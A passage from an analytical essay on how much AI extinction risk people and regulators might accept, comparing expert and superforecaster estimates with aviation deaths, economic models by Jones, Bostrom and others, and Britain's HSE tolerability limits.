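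AI progressed very quickly in the four years after the tournament, but the 2026 panel's medians of 2 and 10 per cent for almost the same outcome fall within the tournament's range. This suggests that expert opinion about a catastrophe of this size has not changed dramatically, although the two projects recruited different people and the newer one asked them to assume a particular speed of AI progress.

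*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk searched together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. The concerned participants, all specialists, predicted a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12 per cent. The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups, a factor of more than 160, exaggerates how divided experts are in general.

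### Why some experts see little danger

One reason for a low estimate is that killing everyone is much harder than killing very many people. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 800 million alive. In the tournament, superforecasters thought a catastrophe more than five times as likely as extinction, and AI experts thought it four times as likely. Panellists who expected smaller disasters to bring in strict rules had another reason for a low estimate, because they thought the worst outcomes would require governments to ignore repeated warnings.

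Yann LeCun, founder of the AI company AMI Labs, regards any estimate as a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent. If LeCun accepted that figure and thought doom from AI ten times less likely, his estimate would still be 0.4 per cent, almost the same as their forecast for extinction from AI.

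Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The researchers surveyed tended to regard today's AI as a normal technology. Someone who sees AI that way might expect people to find and correct its faults, as they have with cars and medicines.

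However, no single worry dominated that survey. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse with 10, misinformation with 9 and jobs with 7. A researcher could put extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about harm that AI is already causing. AI Impacts notes that the survey was 53 per cent larger than its own but only 4 per cent of those invited took part, so self-selection could have affected it more.

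### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel's article gives the multiples of 4,000 and 30,000 without showing the calculation, but both can be reproduced from the tournament's figures. The following steps are a reconstruction that assumes a world population of 8.2 billion.

1. A 0.38 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by 8.2 billion people, gives about 31 million expected deaths.
2. Subtracting extinction from the 2.13 per cent chance of catastrophe leaves 1.75 per cent for disasters that some people survive. If each of these kills exactly a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, they add about 14 million expected deaths.
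3. The total is about 45.5 million. Spread evenly over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100, it comes to about 607,000 deaths a year.
4. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the result for AI is about 4,000 times higher.

The AI experts' figures of 3 and 12 per cent give 320 million expected deaths, or 4.3 million a year. That is about 28,000 times the number of people who die in aviation each year.

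Noetel also compares the danger to five Dreamliner passenger jets crashing every day. With 330 people on each, that makes about 602,000 deaths a year. All three of his figures match this method, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although he may have used a slightly different population or period.

In symbols, if *e* is the chance of extinction and *c* the chance of any catastrophe, including extinction, the expected number of deaths per year is

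8.2 billion × (0.9*e* + 0.1*c*) / 75.

Extinction accounts for more than two-thirds of the superforecasters' total despite its low probability, because it kills ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe. The headline multiple therefore depends mostly on their 0.38 per cent forecast for extinction. If that forecast were zero and the chance of catastrophe were unchanged, the multiple would fall from 4,000 to about 1,600.

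One cautious assumption in the method is that every catastrophe short of extinction kills only a tenth of humanity, the minimum that counts as a catastrophe. If such disasters killed 30 per cent on average, the superforecasters' multiple would be about 6,600. The cautious assumption may be why Noetel writes "at least 4,000 times higher".

### Problems with the comparison

Aviation's 150 deaths a year come from accident records, while AI's 607,000 come from superforecasters' judgments about something that has never happened. If their estimates are ten times too high, the multiple is 400, and if they are ten times too low, it is 40,000. A reader who sees only "4,000 times riskier" can't tell that the uncertainty is so large. Any such comparison has to use judgment for AI, because there will never be a record of human extinctions. But it would be more accurate to present 4,000 as what one group's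 opinion implies than as a measurement.

The method also turns one possible disaster into a steady loss of about 607,000 lives a year, which would not occur whether or not the disaster happened. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 98 per cent chance that no AI catastrophe of this size happens by 2100. If one does happen, it kills at least 820 million people.

Averages like this are still useful for comparing dangers if only the expected number of deaths matters. But many people care about more than that, and may consider one disaster that ends humanity worse than separate accidents with the same expected number of deaths, because after an accident other people live on and can make flying safer. For them, a multiple based on expected deaths understates the gap between AI and aviation.

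Correcting the timing would narrow the gap. Noetel describes the daily Dreamliner crashes as the risk Australians currently face, but the forecasters expected nearly all the danger to come later. The superforecasters' 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 amounts to about 82,000 expected deaths if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. Over the eight years from the tournament to 2030, that is about 10,000 deaths a year, or 70 times aviation's toll. The AI experts' 0.35 per cent chance works out to about 2,400 times aviation's toll.

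Total deaths also depend on how much people fly. At a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight, 150 deaths a year imply about 4.5 billion passenger journeys, or roughly one every two years for each person on Earth. If people flew half as much, aviation would kill about 75 people a year, and AI would appear 8,000 times riskier than aviation even though neither technology had become safer or more dangerous.

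Comparing the risks to one person avoids this problem. The superforecasters' figures imply an average risk of death from AI of about 1 in 13,500 per person per year. Someone who takes four flights a year has a risk of about 1 in 7.5 million from flying, so for that person AI is about 550 times riskier. This multiple is much smaller than 4,000, but it is still very large for anyone who wants AI to be as safe as flying.

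### When the gap closes

Even low estimates of extinction risk can imply far more deaths than aviation causes. If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent refers entirely to extinction, it implies about 131,000 deaths a year, or 870 times aviation's toll. To match aviation's 150 deaths a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 730,000, with no chance of a lesser catastrophe. The American graduates asked for odds gave a median of 1 in 30 million, which implies about one-fortieth as many deaths as aviation causes.

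Changing the limit makes far more difference. The table compares each estimate with aviation's deaths and with a 1 per cent limit on the chance of catastrophe by 2100:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Multiple of aviation's deaths | Multiple of a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 12%, including 3% for extinction | 28,000 | 12 |
| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | 10% | At least 7,200 | 10 |
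| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.13%, including 0.38% for extinction | 4,000 | 2.1 |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | 2% | At least 1,400 | 2 |
| Sceptics, adversarial collaboration | 0.12%, all counted as extinction | 870 | 0.12 |

The 2026 panel's multiples of aviation's toll are minimums because they are based on the deaths of only a tenth of humanity. The table leaves out the 2023 survey of AI researchers because its 5 per cent estimate included futures in which humanity loses control but survives, so nobody can convert it into deaths. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years comes to 82 million expected deaths a year, or about 550,000 times aviation's toll.

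Whether the risk exceeds a 1 per cent limit depends on which experts are right. The AI experts' estimate is far above the limit, the superforecasters' is about twice the limit, and the sceptics' is well below it. If the limit applies only to extinction, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is also below it, while the AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent is three times the limit.

A 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 7,000 times aviation's toll, so anyone willing to accept that chance would accept more danger than the 4,000-fold excess in Noetel's headline.

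The result also depends on the period that SARA's respondents had in mind. If they imagined a 1 per cent risk over the next few years, the 2026 panel's forecast for 2030 would equal that limit with rapid progress and be about a twelfth of it with slow progress. If they imagined a 1 per cent risk every year, almost every estimate in the table would be far below what they accepted.

The gap is larger than the last column of the table shows for the half of respondents who refused the bargain. For anyone whose limit is zero, any estimate above zero is too high. Even the sceptics' estimate is slightly above a limit of 0.1 per cent for existential catastrophe by 2100.

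## What economic models say a person should accept

Economists have calculated how much extinction risk a person should accept in return for AI's possible benefits, and many of their answers are far higher than the limits people give in surveys. In the simplest calculation, someone who stands to gain 20 years of life should accept a risk of up to one in three. Half of SARA's respondents refused a 1 per cent risk for 20 extra years and a solution to climate change. The simplest calculation leaves out other people and the option of waiting for safer AI, and including either can bring the limit below 1 per cent.

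### The cut-off

Suppose a person can take a gamble that kills her with probability *p*. Let U₀ be the value of the life she will have if she refuses, and U₁ the value of her life if she accepts and the gamble succeeds. Economists call this value utility and set it at zero for death. Accepting is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × U₁ > U₀.

The highest acceptable risk, *p**, makes the two sides equal:

*p** = 1 − U₀/U₁.

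Suppose a person has 40 years left and could gain 20 more by taking a gamble that would kill her at once if it failed. If she cares only about her own years and values them all equally, her utility is 40 without the gamble (U₀) and 60 if it succeeds (U₁), so she should accept a risk of up to one third. By the same reasoning, about five extra months of life would justify a 1 per cent risk.

The acceptable risk is higher for people with fewer years left. In exchange for the same 20 extra years, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent, and someone with 60 years left up to 25 per cent. The limit is lower for people who value later years less, because the extra years come at the end of life. If the person with 40 years left values each year about 3 per cent less than the one before, her limit falls from 33 to roughly 16 per cent.

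Extra wealth is harder to include in the formula, because money and life must be measured in a common unit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. We can therefore set the utility of a year today at 6, on a scale where a 1 per cent rise in consumption adds 0.01. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's consumption by ten and leaves lifespans unchanged.

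The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With *c* for consumption as a multiple of today's,

u(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*.

A tenfold rise brings utility to 8.3, and *p** is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 per cent. If the coefficient is 2,

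u(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Utility then rises only to 6.9, and *p** is about 13 per cent.

In the second case, utility can never exceed 7. Doubling today's consumption adds 0.5, raising it to ten times today's level adds another 0.4, and any further increase adds at most 0.1. This is a reasonable picture of what money does for people. They spend their first dollars on food and heating and later ones on less important things, such as a larger car, and they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 14 per cent (1 − 6/7).

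People who are already rich have less to gain. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 26 per cent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes ten times the average should accept only 1.3 per cent.

### Growth and longer lives

Jones first considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every year of use. In the model, people should keep using it as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption. That ratio starts at 6, so the product is 6 per cent, below the growth rate of 10 per cent. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

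With logarithmic utility, people should stop using AI after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a total extinction risk of one in three. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start in either case. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration, so the results mainly show how much the answer depends on them.

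His second model is closer to the survey questions, because society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live to 100 on average. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a 4.9 per cent risk for 10 per cent growth, and 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. The 7.1 per cent is about half the 14 per cent from the example above, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of the same gain without AI.

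In Jones's model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than extra income does. With 10 per cent growth, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent if AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life can replace years that the gamble puts at risk. SARA's bargain therefore offered the kind of benefit that justifies the most risk in the model.

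### A much stricter model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the important decisions. In their central case, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75, the future counts for 3 per cent less each year, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for all humanity should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 per cent.)

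| Benefit | Coefficient about 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones: infinite consumption | 93% | – | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Jones: 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | – |

Most of the difference comes from Growiec and Prettner's assumption that a person at bare subsistence has zero utility. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With a coefficient of 1.5, they are already within half a per cent of the highest utility that money can bring, so no amount of wealth could justify a risk of even half a per cent.

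The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or some $17 million for an average American. Jones's ratio of six comes from estimates of what people give up for safety. Using six in Growiec and Prettner's central case, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Their low figure therefore only weakly supports the public's caution.

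Economic estimates of the value of safety imply that, even with logarithmic utility, which makes the planner tolerant of risk, humanity should give up 87.5 per cent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. A person can therefore accept a danger when the only alternative is no advanced AI, and still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it.

### Bostrom's surgery

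The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive will die anyway, most within decades, and he counts 170,000 deaths a day. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 more years of life instead of 40. Building it would then raise life expectancy if the probability of extinction were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

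Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent is sensitive to its assumptions. He observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, although the formula treats that as a break-even bet. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year lowers the limit to 44 per cent. The limit also depends on the assumption that superintelligence will almost abolish ageing if it doesn't kill everyone.

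Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer too convenient and thinks Bostrom should answer for what he chose to publish first. Häggström also expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse as absurd if they were offered the chance to live to 1,000 in return. About half of SARA's respondents did not refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe for a much smaller reward, which suggests that he is only partly right.

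### Losing more than one's own years

The person in the first example cares about nobody else. Let *S* be the value she places on everything beyond her own life that extinction would destroy and that AI would not improve. She keeps *S* if she refuses the gamble or if it succeeds, so her limit becomes

*p** = (U₁ − U₀) / (U₁ + *S*).

With 40 years left and 20 to gain, her limit is one third when *S* is zero and 1 per cent when *S* is worth 1,940 years of her own life. Anyone who would give up her remaining 40 years to make extinction about two percentage points less likely values *S* that highly, so the 1 per cent limit requires less altruism than it may seem to. Anna, whose limit is 0.1 per cent, would have to be willing to make the same sacrifice for a reduction of 0.2 points.

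Love for one's children does not necessarily produce a large *S*, because living children would share the benefits. Suppose a mother with 40 years left has two children with 70 years each, values their years as much as her own, and expects each of the three to gain 20. U₀ is 180 and U₁ is 240, so her limit is still 25 per cent. Bostrom similarly thinks that grandparents' wish to wait for their grandchildren's sake is roughly cancelled out by young people's wish to save their grandparents.

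*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, treats having children as a partial hedge against one's own death, but not against human extinction, which nobody survives. A father might therefore accept a 1 per cent risk to his own life for his family's benefit but refuse a 1 per cent risk to the whole family, including himself.

Accounting for future generations can raise or lower the highest extinction risk worth accepting. When Jones gives the future more weight in his model of infinite consumption, this limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also lengthens lives, the limit rises above 90 per cent, partly because everyone born later lives longer too and partly because the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler version, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a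 risk of 50 per cent.

But these calculations compare AI now with no AI ever. If people born in 2200 could have the same long lives thanks to safer AI built in 2060, taking the risk today gives them almost nothing, while extinction would prevent them from being born. Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations, as he argued in 2003. For anyone who cares about those generations, this is probably the strongest reason for a low limit on the risk.

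People also fear losing things that outlast any one person, such as a language, a body of music or a scientific project, and many work on things they expect others to finish. Jones's model leaves out such losses. It treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each individual's risk is the same. He concedes that many people consider the extinction risk worse and that their view could justify stricter limits.

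Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looks for the best gamble for humanity as a whole and finds that risks of a few per cent can easily be rational. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Bostrom compares the decision to surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and this operation would have more than eight billion patients. They would disagree even if they all used the formula. Under it, a person with 8 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent to gain another 20 years, while a person with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 per cent. A 50 per cent risk would therefore be acceptable to the first person, but imposing it would wrong the second.

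Someone whose own limit is 20 per cent may tell a pollster 1 per cent, or zero, because she doesn't think she is entitled to gamble with her neighbours' lives. No value of *S* captures this objection, which is about who decides. Bostrom remarks that his probability could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his cut-off would permit a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100, provided the other three gained 1,400 years of life each. Hardly anyone would let a company do that, even if it raised average life expectancy.

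Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that asking everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree.

### Doubts about the benefits

A person may also doubt that the reward will come. Let *b* be the chance that she gets the 20 extra years if she survives the gamble, so that U₁ is 40 + 20*b*. If she puts *b* at 50 per cent, the highest risk she should accept falls from 33 to 20 per cent. If she puts it at 10 per cent, the limit is about 5 per cent. Doubt about the reward would justify refusing a 1 per cent risk only if she put *b* no higher than about 2 per cent.

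Even if average consumption rose tenfold, most of the money might go to the owners of AI companies, and some people might gain nothing. For someone whose life stayed the same, U₁ would equal U₀, so the limit on acceptable extinction risk would be zero.

These are sensible doubts about real AI, but SARA's bargain stipulated the benefits.

### The value of waiting

So far the alternative to the gamble has been a life without advanced AI. If a safer version may come later, the right comparison is with waiting. Call the value of waiting U_w, so that

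*p** = 1 − U_w/U₁.

Whenever waiting is better than giving up AI altogether, U_w is larger than U₀ and the limit is lower.

If a ten-year delay would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, as in SARA's delay question, the person with 40 years left could wait and still gain her 20 years. She would live through the ten years and then have a 99.5 per cent chance of 50 more, so U_w is 10 + 0.995 × 50, or 59.75. The highest risk she should accept today is therefore 1 − 59.75/60, or about 0.4 per cent. She should refuse the 1 per cent risk that half of SARA's respondents refused, even though she cares about nobody else and makes no mistake.

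Waiting benefits her only if she survives it. If she had a 10 per cent chance of dying during the delay from an illness that AI could cure at once, with death coming after five years on average, U_w would drop to 54.3 and her limit would rise to 9.5 per cent. Older and sicker people therefore have good reason to accept more risk rather than wait.

Bostrom's timing model includes such deaths. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. It follows from his equations that launching now is better than waiting only if the risk is below

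(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + *r*).

| Reduction in risk from each year of safety research | Highest risk at which to launch now |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

The 97 per cent limit applies only if waiting does not make AI safer. If AI safety improves rapidly, Bostrom's assumptions give a limit as low as the one many Australians expressed.

The recommended waits are mostly short. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and about nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Self-interest of this kind can explain why people would wait ten years, but it less easily explains why a majority in SARA favoured waiting 50.

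When to pause is a separate problem. Bostrom favours moving quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready and then stopping for months or a few years, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that stronger models may make safety research more productive, but that waiting for them leaves people unprotected from earlier dangers.

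A pause can also fail. Bostrom worries that development might move to less scrupulous countries, or that a temporary halt might become permanent, and either would reduce U_w. The calculations are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's model and later found an error in the code. The corrected version shows that pausing is best in some cases.

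### Telling reasons from mistakes

A low limit on the acceptable probability of extinction is reasonable if it comes from concern for later generations, respect for other people's consent or the expectation of safer AI. It is a mistake if it comes from thinking that life without AI carries no danger, since people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. It is also a mistake if it comes from zero-risk bias, which is the preference for eliminating one risk entirely over a larger reduction in total risk. But some people hold a protected value, meaning one they refuse to trade for any benefit, and this is a moral position that can't be shown wrong with the formula.

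A high limit on acceptable risk can be just as mistaken as a low one. Someone may accept a 1 per cent risk because it feels negligible, or because she wrongly assumes that the offer will never come again. The formula does not justify her choice if she would have preferred to wait.

Pollsters could separate many of these cases by first asking whether people would accept a medical treatment with the same odds, a 1 per cent risk of death for the patient alone and 20 extra years of life if it works. People who would take the treatment but refuse the global gamble are probably thinking of others. If some of the rest change their minds when told that AI will never become safer, they had been expecting a lower risk later. Those who refuse even the treatment may place little value on extra years of old age, or may be put off by any risk of death stated as a number.

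## Whether public answers should set the limit

Regulators have set limits on deadly risks for decades. Public attitudes influenced those limits, but regulators did not take them directly from polls. Survey answers could influence limits on AI risk in a similar way. They are too imprecise to set an exact number, but they are a good reason not to leave the choice to the companies that build AI. No government or AI company appears to have adopted a numerical limit on extinction risk based on public opinion.

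### What people put up with and what they ask for

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept from their behaviour. He reasoned that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers by trial, error and correction, so accident statistics for established technologies should show that balance.

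For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value for the benefit. He valued a voluntary activity, such as skiing, by what the average participant spent on it, and an involuntary exposure, such as living with electric power, by its contribution to the average person's income. At the same level of benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary exposures. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

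But people sometimes take risks that they would refuse if they had other options or knew the danger. A miner may take a dangerous job because his town offers no other, and a smoker in 1940 may not have known that cigarettes cause cancer. A researcher who infers acceptance from accident statistics would count both as having accepted the risk. The 1,000-fold difference may also have causes other than choice. Involuntary dangers, such as nuclear accidents, often threaten many people at once and frighten them more than skiing does, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of consent.

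Society cannot set a limit on extinction risk by trial and error, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. People also cannot opt out of the risk, so their behaviour does not show whether they accept it.

In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking, vaccinations and bicycles. Participants also said how much riskier each one could become and still be acceptable, or how much safer it would have to be. The researchers explained that "acceptable" meant safe enough that making it safer would not be worthwhile.

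Participants generally thought that existing risks were too high. They saw little connection between how dangerous an activity was and how much good it did, which counts against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance. When they adjusted each risk to a level they would accept, they allowed more risk for activities with larger benefits. Their limits also depended on qualities such as how much dread an activity inspired and how well people understood it.

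The obvious objections are that 76 members of a civic organisation don't represent a country and that they gave up nothing by asking for more safety. They also answered in multiples, such as "ten times safer". This let them avoid the tiny probabilities that cause so much trouble in AI surveys, but a multiple needs a known starting point, and extinction has no known starting point like the one accident records provide for motorcycles.

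But when researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, people ranked the risks in nearly the same order.

### How a regulator sets a limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace dangers, turns judgments like these into rules by dividing risks into three bands. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, describes the system. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. Risks in the middle band are tolerable as long as the people responsible have reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

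| Boundary | One person's risk of death per year | Same yearly risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers above | 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% |
| Unacceptable for the public above | 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% |
| Broadly acceptable for both below | 1 in a million | 0.0075% |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. It protects people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society" without having chosen it. Most actual risks are far below these limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work.

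In the middle band, companies have to weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001. Suppose an alarm costs £150,000 and would save a tenth of a life on average, a benefit worth £100,000. The alarm would fail an ordinary cost–benefit analysis. But HSE can favour safety by excusing a company only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, and a cost of one and a half times the benefit probably isn't.

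AI's place in this system depends on whose forecast is right. The superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament imply an average risk of death of about 1 in 13,500 a year, just inside the tolerable band. The AI experts' figures imply about 1 in 1,900, five times the limit for the public. Even in the tolerable band, developers would have to do a great deal to reduce the risk. A precaution that cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 820,000 lives on average, which would justify spending £820 billion at the value HSE placed on preventing a death in 2001.

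HSE describes such boundaries as the outcome of long deliberation and negotiation, and it did not take its numbers from a survey. It calls the boundaries guidelines that people should interpret with common sense. Public concern can also override them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, officials proposed a licensing system for adventure activities, although few people had died in them before. Officials normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous work, such as making explosives. A public consultation supported the proposal, and the rules took effect in 1996.

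The same approach applies in other British industries. The tolerability of risk is central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's decisions about nuclear sites.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years.

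HSE's limit for accidents that kill many people at once can be much stricter than its limit for individuals. Suppose a chemical plant sits next to an estate of 10,000 people, and the only possible serious accident would kill exactly 50 of them. If that accident happens once in 5,000 years on average, each resident's risk of dying in it is 1 in a million a year. HSE would call that risk broadly acceptable for an individual, but the plant would be at the limit of what HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50 people.

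The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. In effect, elected politicians judged whether the residents of a real place should have to live with the risk.

Some economists doubt that large accidents deserve this extra strictness. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, discusses the complaint that officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous disasters, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. Most early deaths do not happen in collective disasters. The complaint is weaker against strict limits on extinction risk, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born.

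HSE's scale stops being usable long before it reaches extinction. HSE warns that its limit for large accidents, fifty deaths every 5,000 years, may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. That limit averages 0.01 deaths a year. If the same average applied to an event that killed all 8.2 billion people, the limit would be once in 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. HSE's limit for an individual member of the public would allow the same event once in 10,000 years. The results differ by a factor of 82 million, largely because the large-accident limit covers one site among many, while extinction would kill everyone at once.

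The scale also relies on regulators being able to learn from repeated accidents. If Britain had 500 sites exactly at the limit, it could expect one such accident every ten years. Three in one decade would suggest that the risk estimates were too low, and HSE could tighten the rules. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make that correction.

HSE also believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Survey respondents who accept no chance of extinction are saying much the same, so a regulator can't dismiss their answer as just a failure to understand probability.

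### Consent and conflicts of interest

The main reason to give public limits weight is that the people in danger haven't agreed to the risk. Skiers choose their risk and construction workers are paid for theirs, but someone who has never used AI would die in an AI-caused extinction along with everyone else. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly judged that users and the public were vulnerable to AI's risks, while responsibility lay mostly with the leading developers and the bodies that govern AI.

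However, a poll can't give consent on everyone's behalf. If 51 per cent of a country would accept a 1 per cent risk, the other 49 per cent still haven't agreed to it. Refusals should therefore count for more than acceptances. Half the respondents in SARA refused the bargain, which is a reason not to impose it on them, but a majority in favour would not be enough to justify imposing it. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would let one person veto any technology. A low limit that protects everyone equally, like HSE's, is a workable compromise.

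A second reason is that developers profit from taking the risk. They would die in an extinction too, so they have some motive to be careful. But they also earn money and prestige that other people don't, and a company that stops while its rivals continue gives up both without removing much of the danger.

Experts take the conflict of interest seriously. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set the thresholds (−1.43), and they gave the second-highest score to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

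Outside regulators already oversee other dangerous industries. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. This comparison supports an independent regulator more directly than it supports a limit taken from a survey, since aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour didn't come from a poll. But a regulator still needs some basis for its limit, and the views of the people at risk are an obvious place to start.

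### The Australian dispute over AI-specific rules

Australians disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argues that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", according to Noetel. Badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste productivity gains, so the Commission would rather rely on existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination.

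Noetel replies that distrust is holding AI back more than regulation is. In SARA, 57 per cent of respondents mentioned privacy when asked what stops people from using AI, and 32 per cent said they didn't trust the companies that make it. He adds that Australians fear too little regulation more than too much, and that experts' estimates of the danger far exceed what the public will tolerate. He argues that consumer laws don't cover the risks of autonomous systems that can pursue goals. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines each have their own rules, and he thinks the public expects the same for AI.

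The figures on distrust are the weaker part of his case. Privacy was the most common worry, and privacy law already exists, so that result supports the Commission's case about as much as his. Using AI is also weak evidence of how much extinction risk people accept, as Anna's daily use of a chatbot illustrates.

Noetel's argument about the gaps in existing law is stronger. Consumer and discrimination laws are largely enforced after someone has been harmed, when a customer complains or a court awards compensation. Nobody could do either after an extinction, so any effective rule would have to apply before a company builds or releases the system. That is a good argument for the mandatory testing and independent audits he recommends, but a regulator can't use it to decide which probability to choose.

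### The case against a public limit

One objection is that people's answers change with the form of the question, so they can't supply an exact number. But official limits are rough too, as all three of HSE's limits for individuals are powers of ten. A regulator could start with the risks that most people refuse however the question is worded, and leave the exact figure to negotiation.

Measurement is a more serious problem, because a limit achieves little if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Engineers can test a braking system repeatedly. If it never fails in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying AI systems by statistical sampling and uses automatic braking as its example,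 but its method doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and nobody can run even one trial of extinction.

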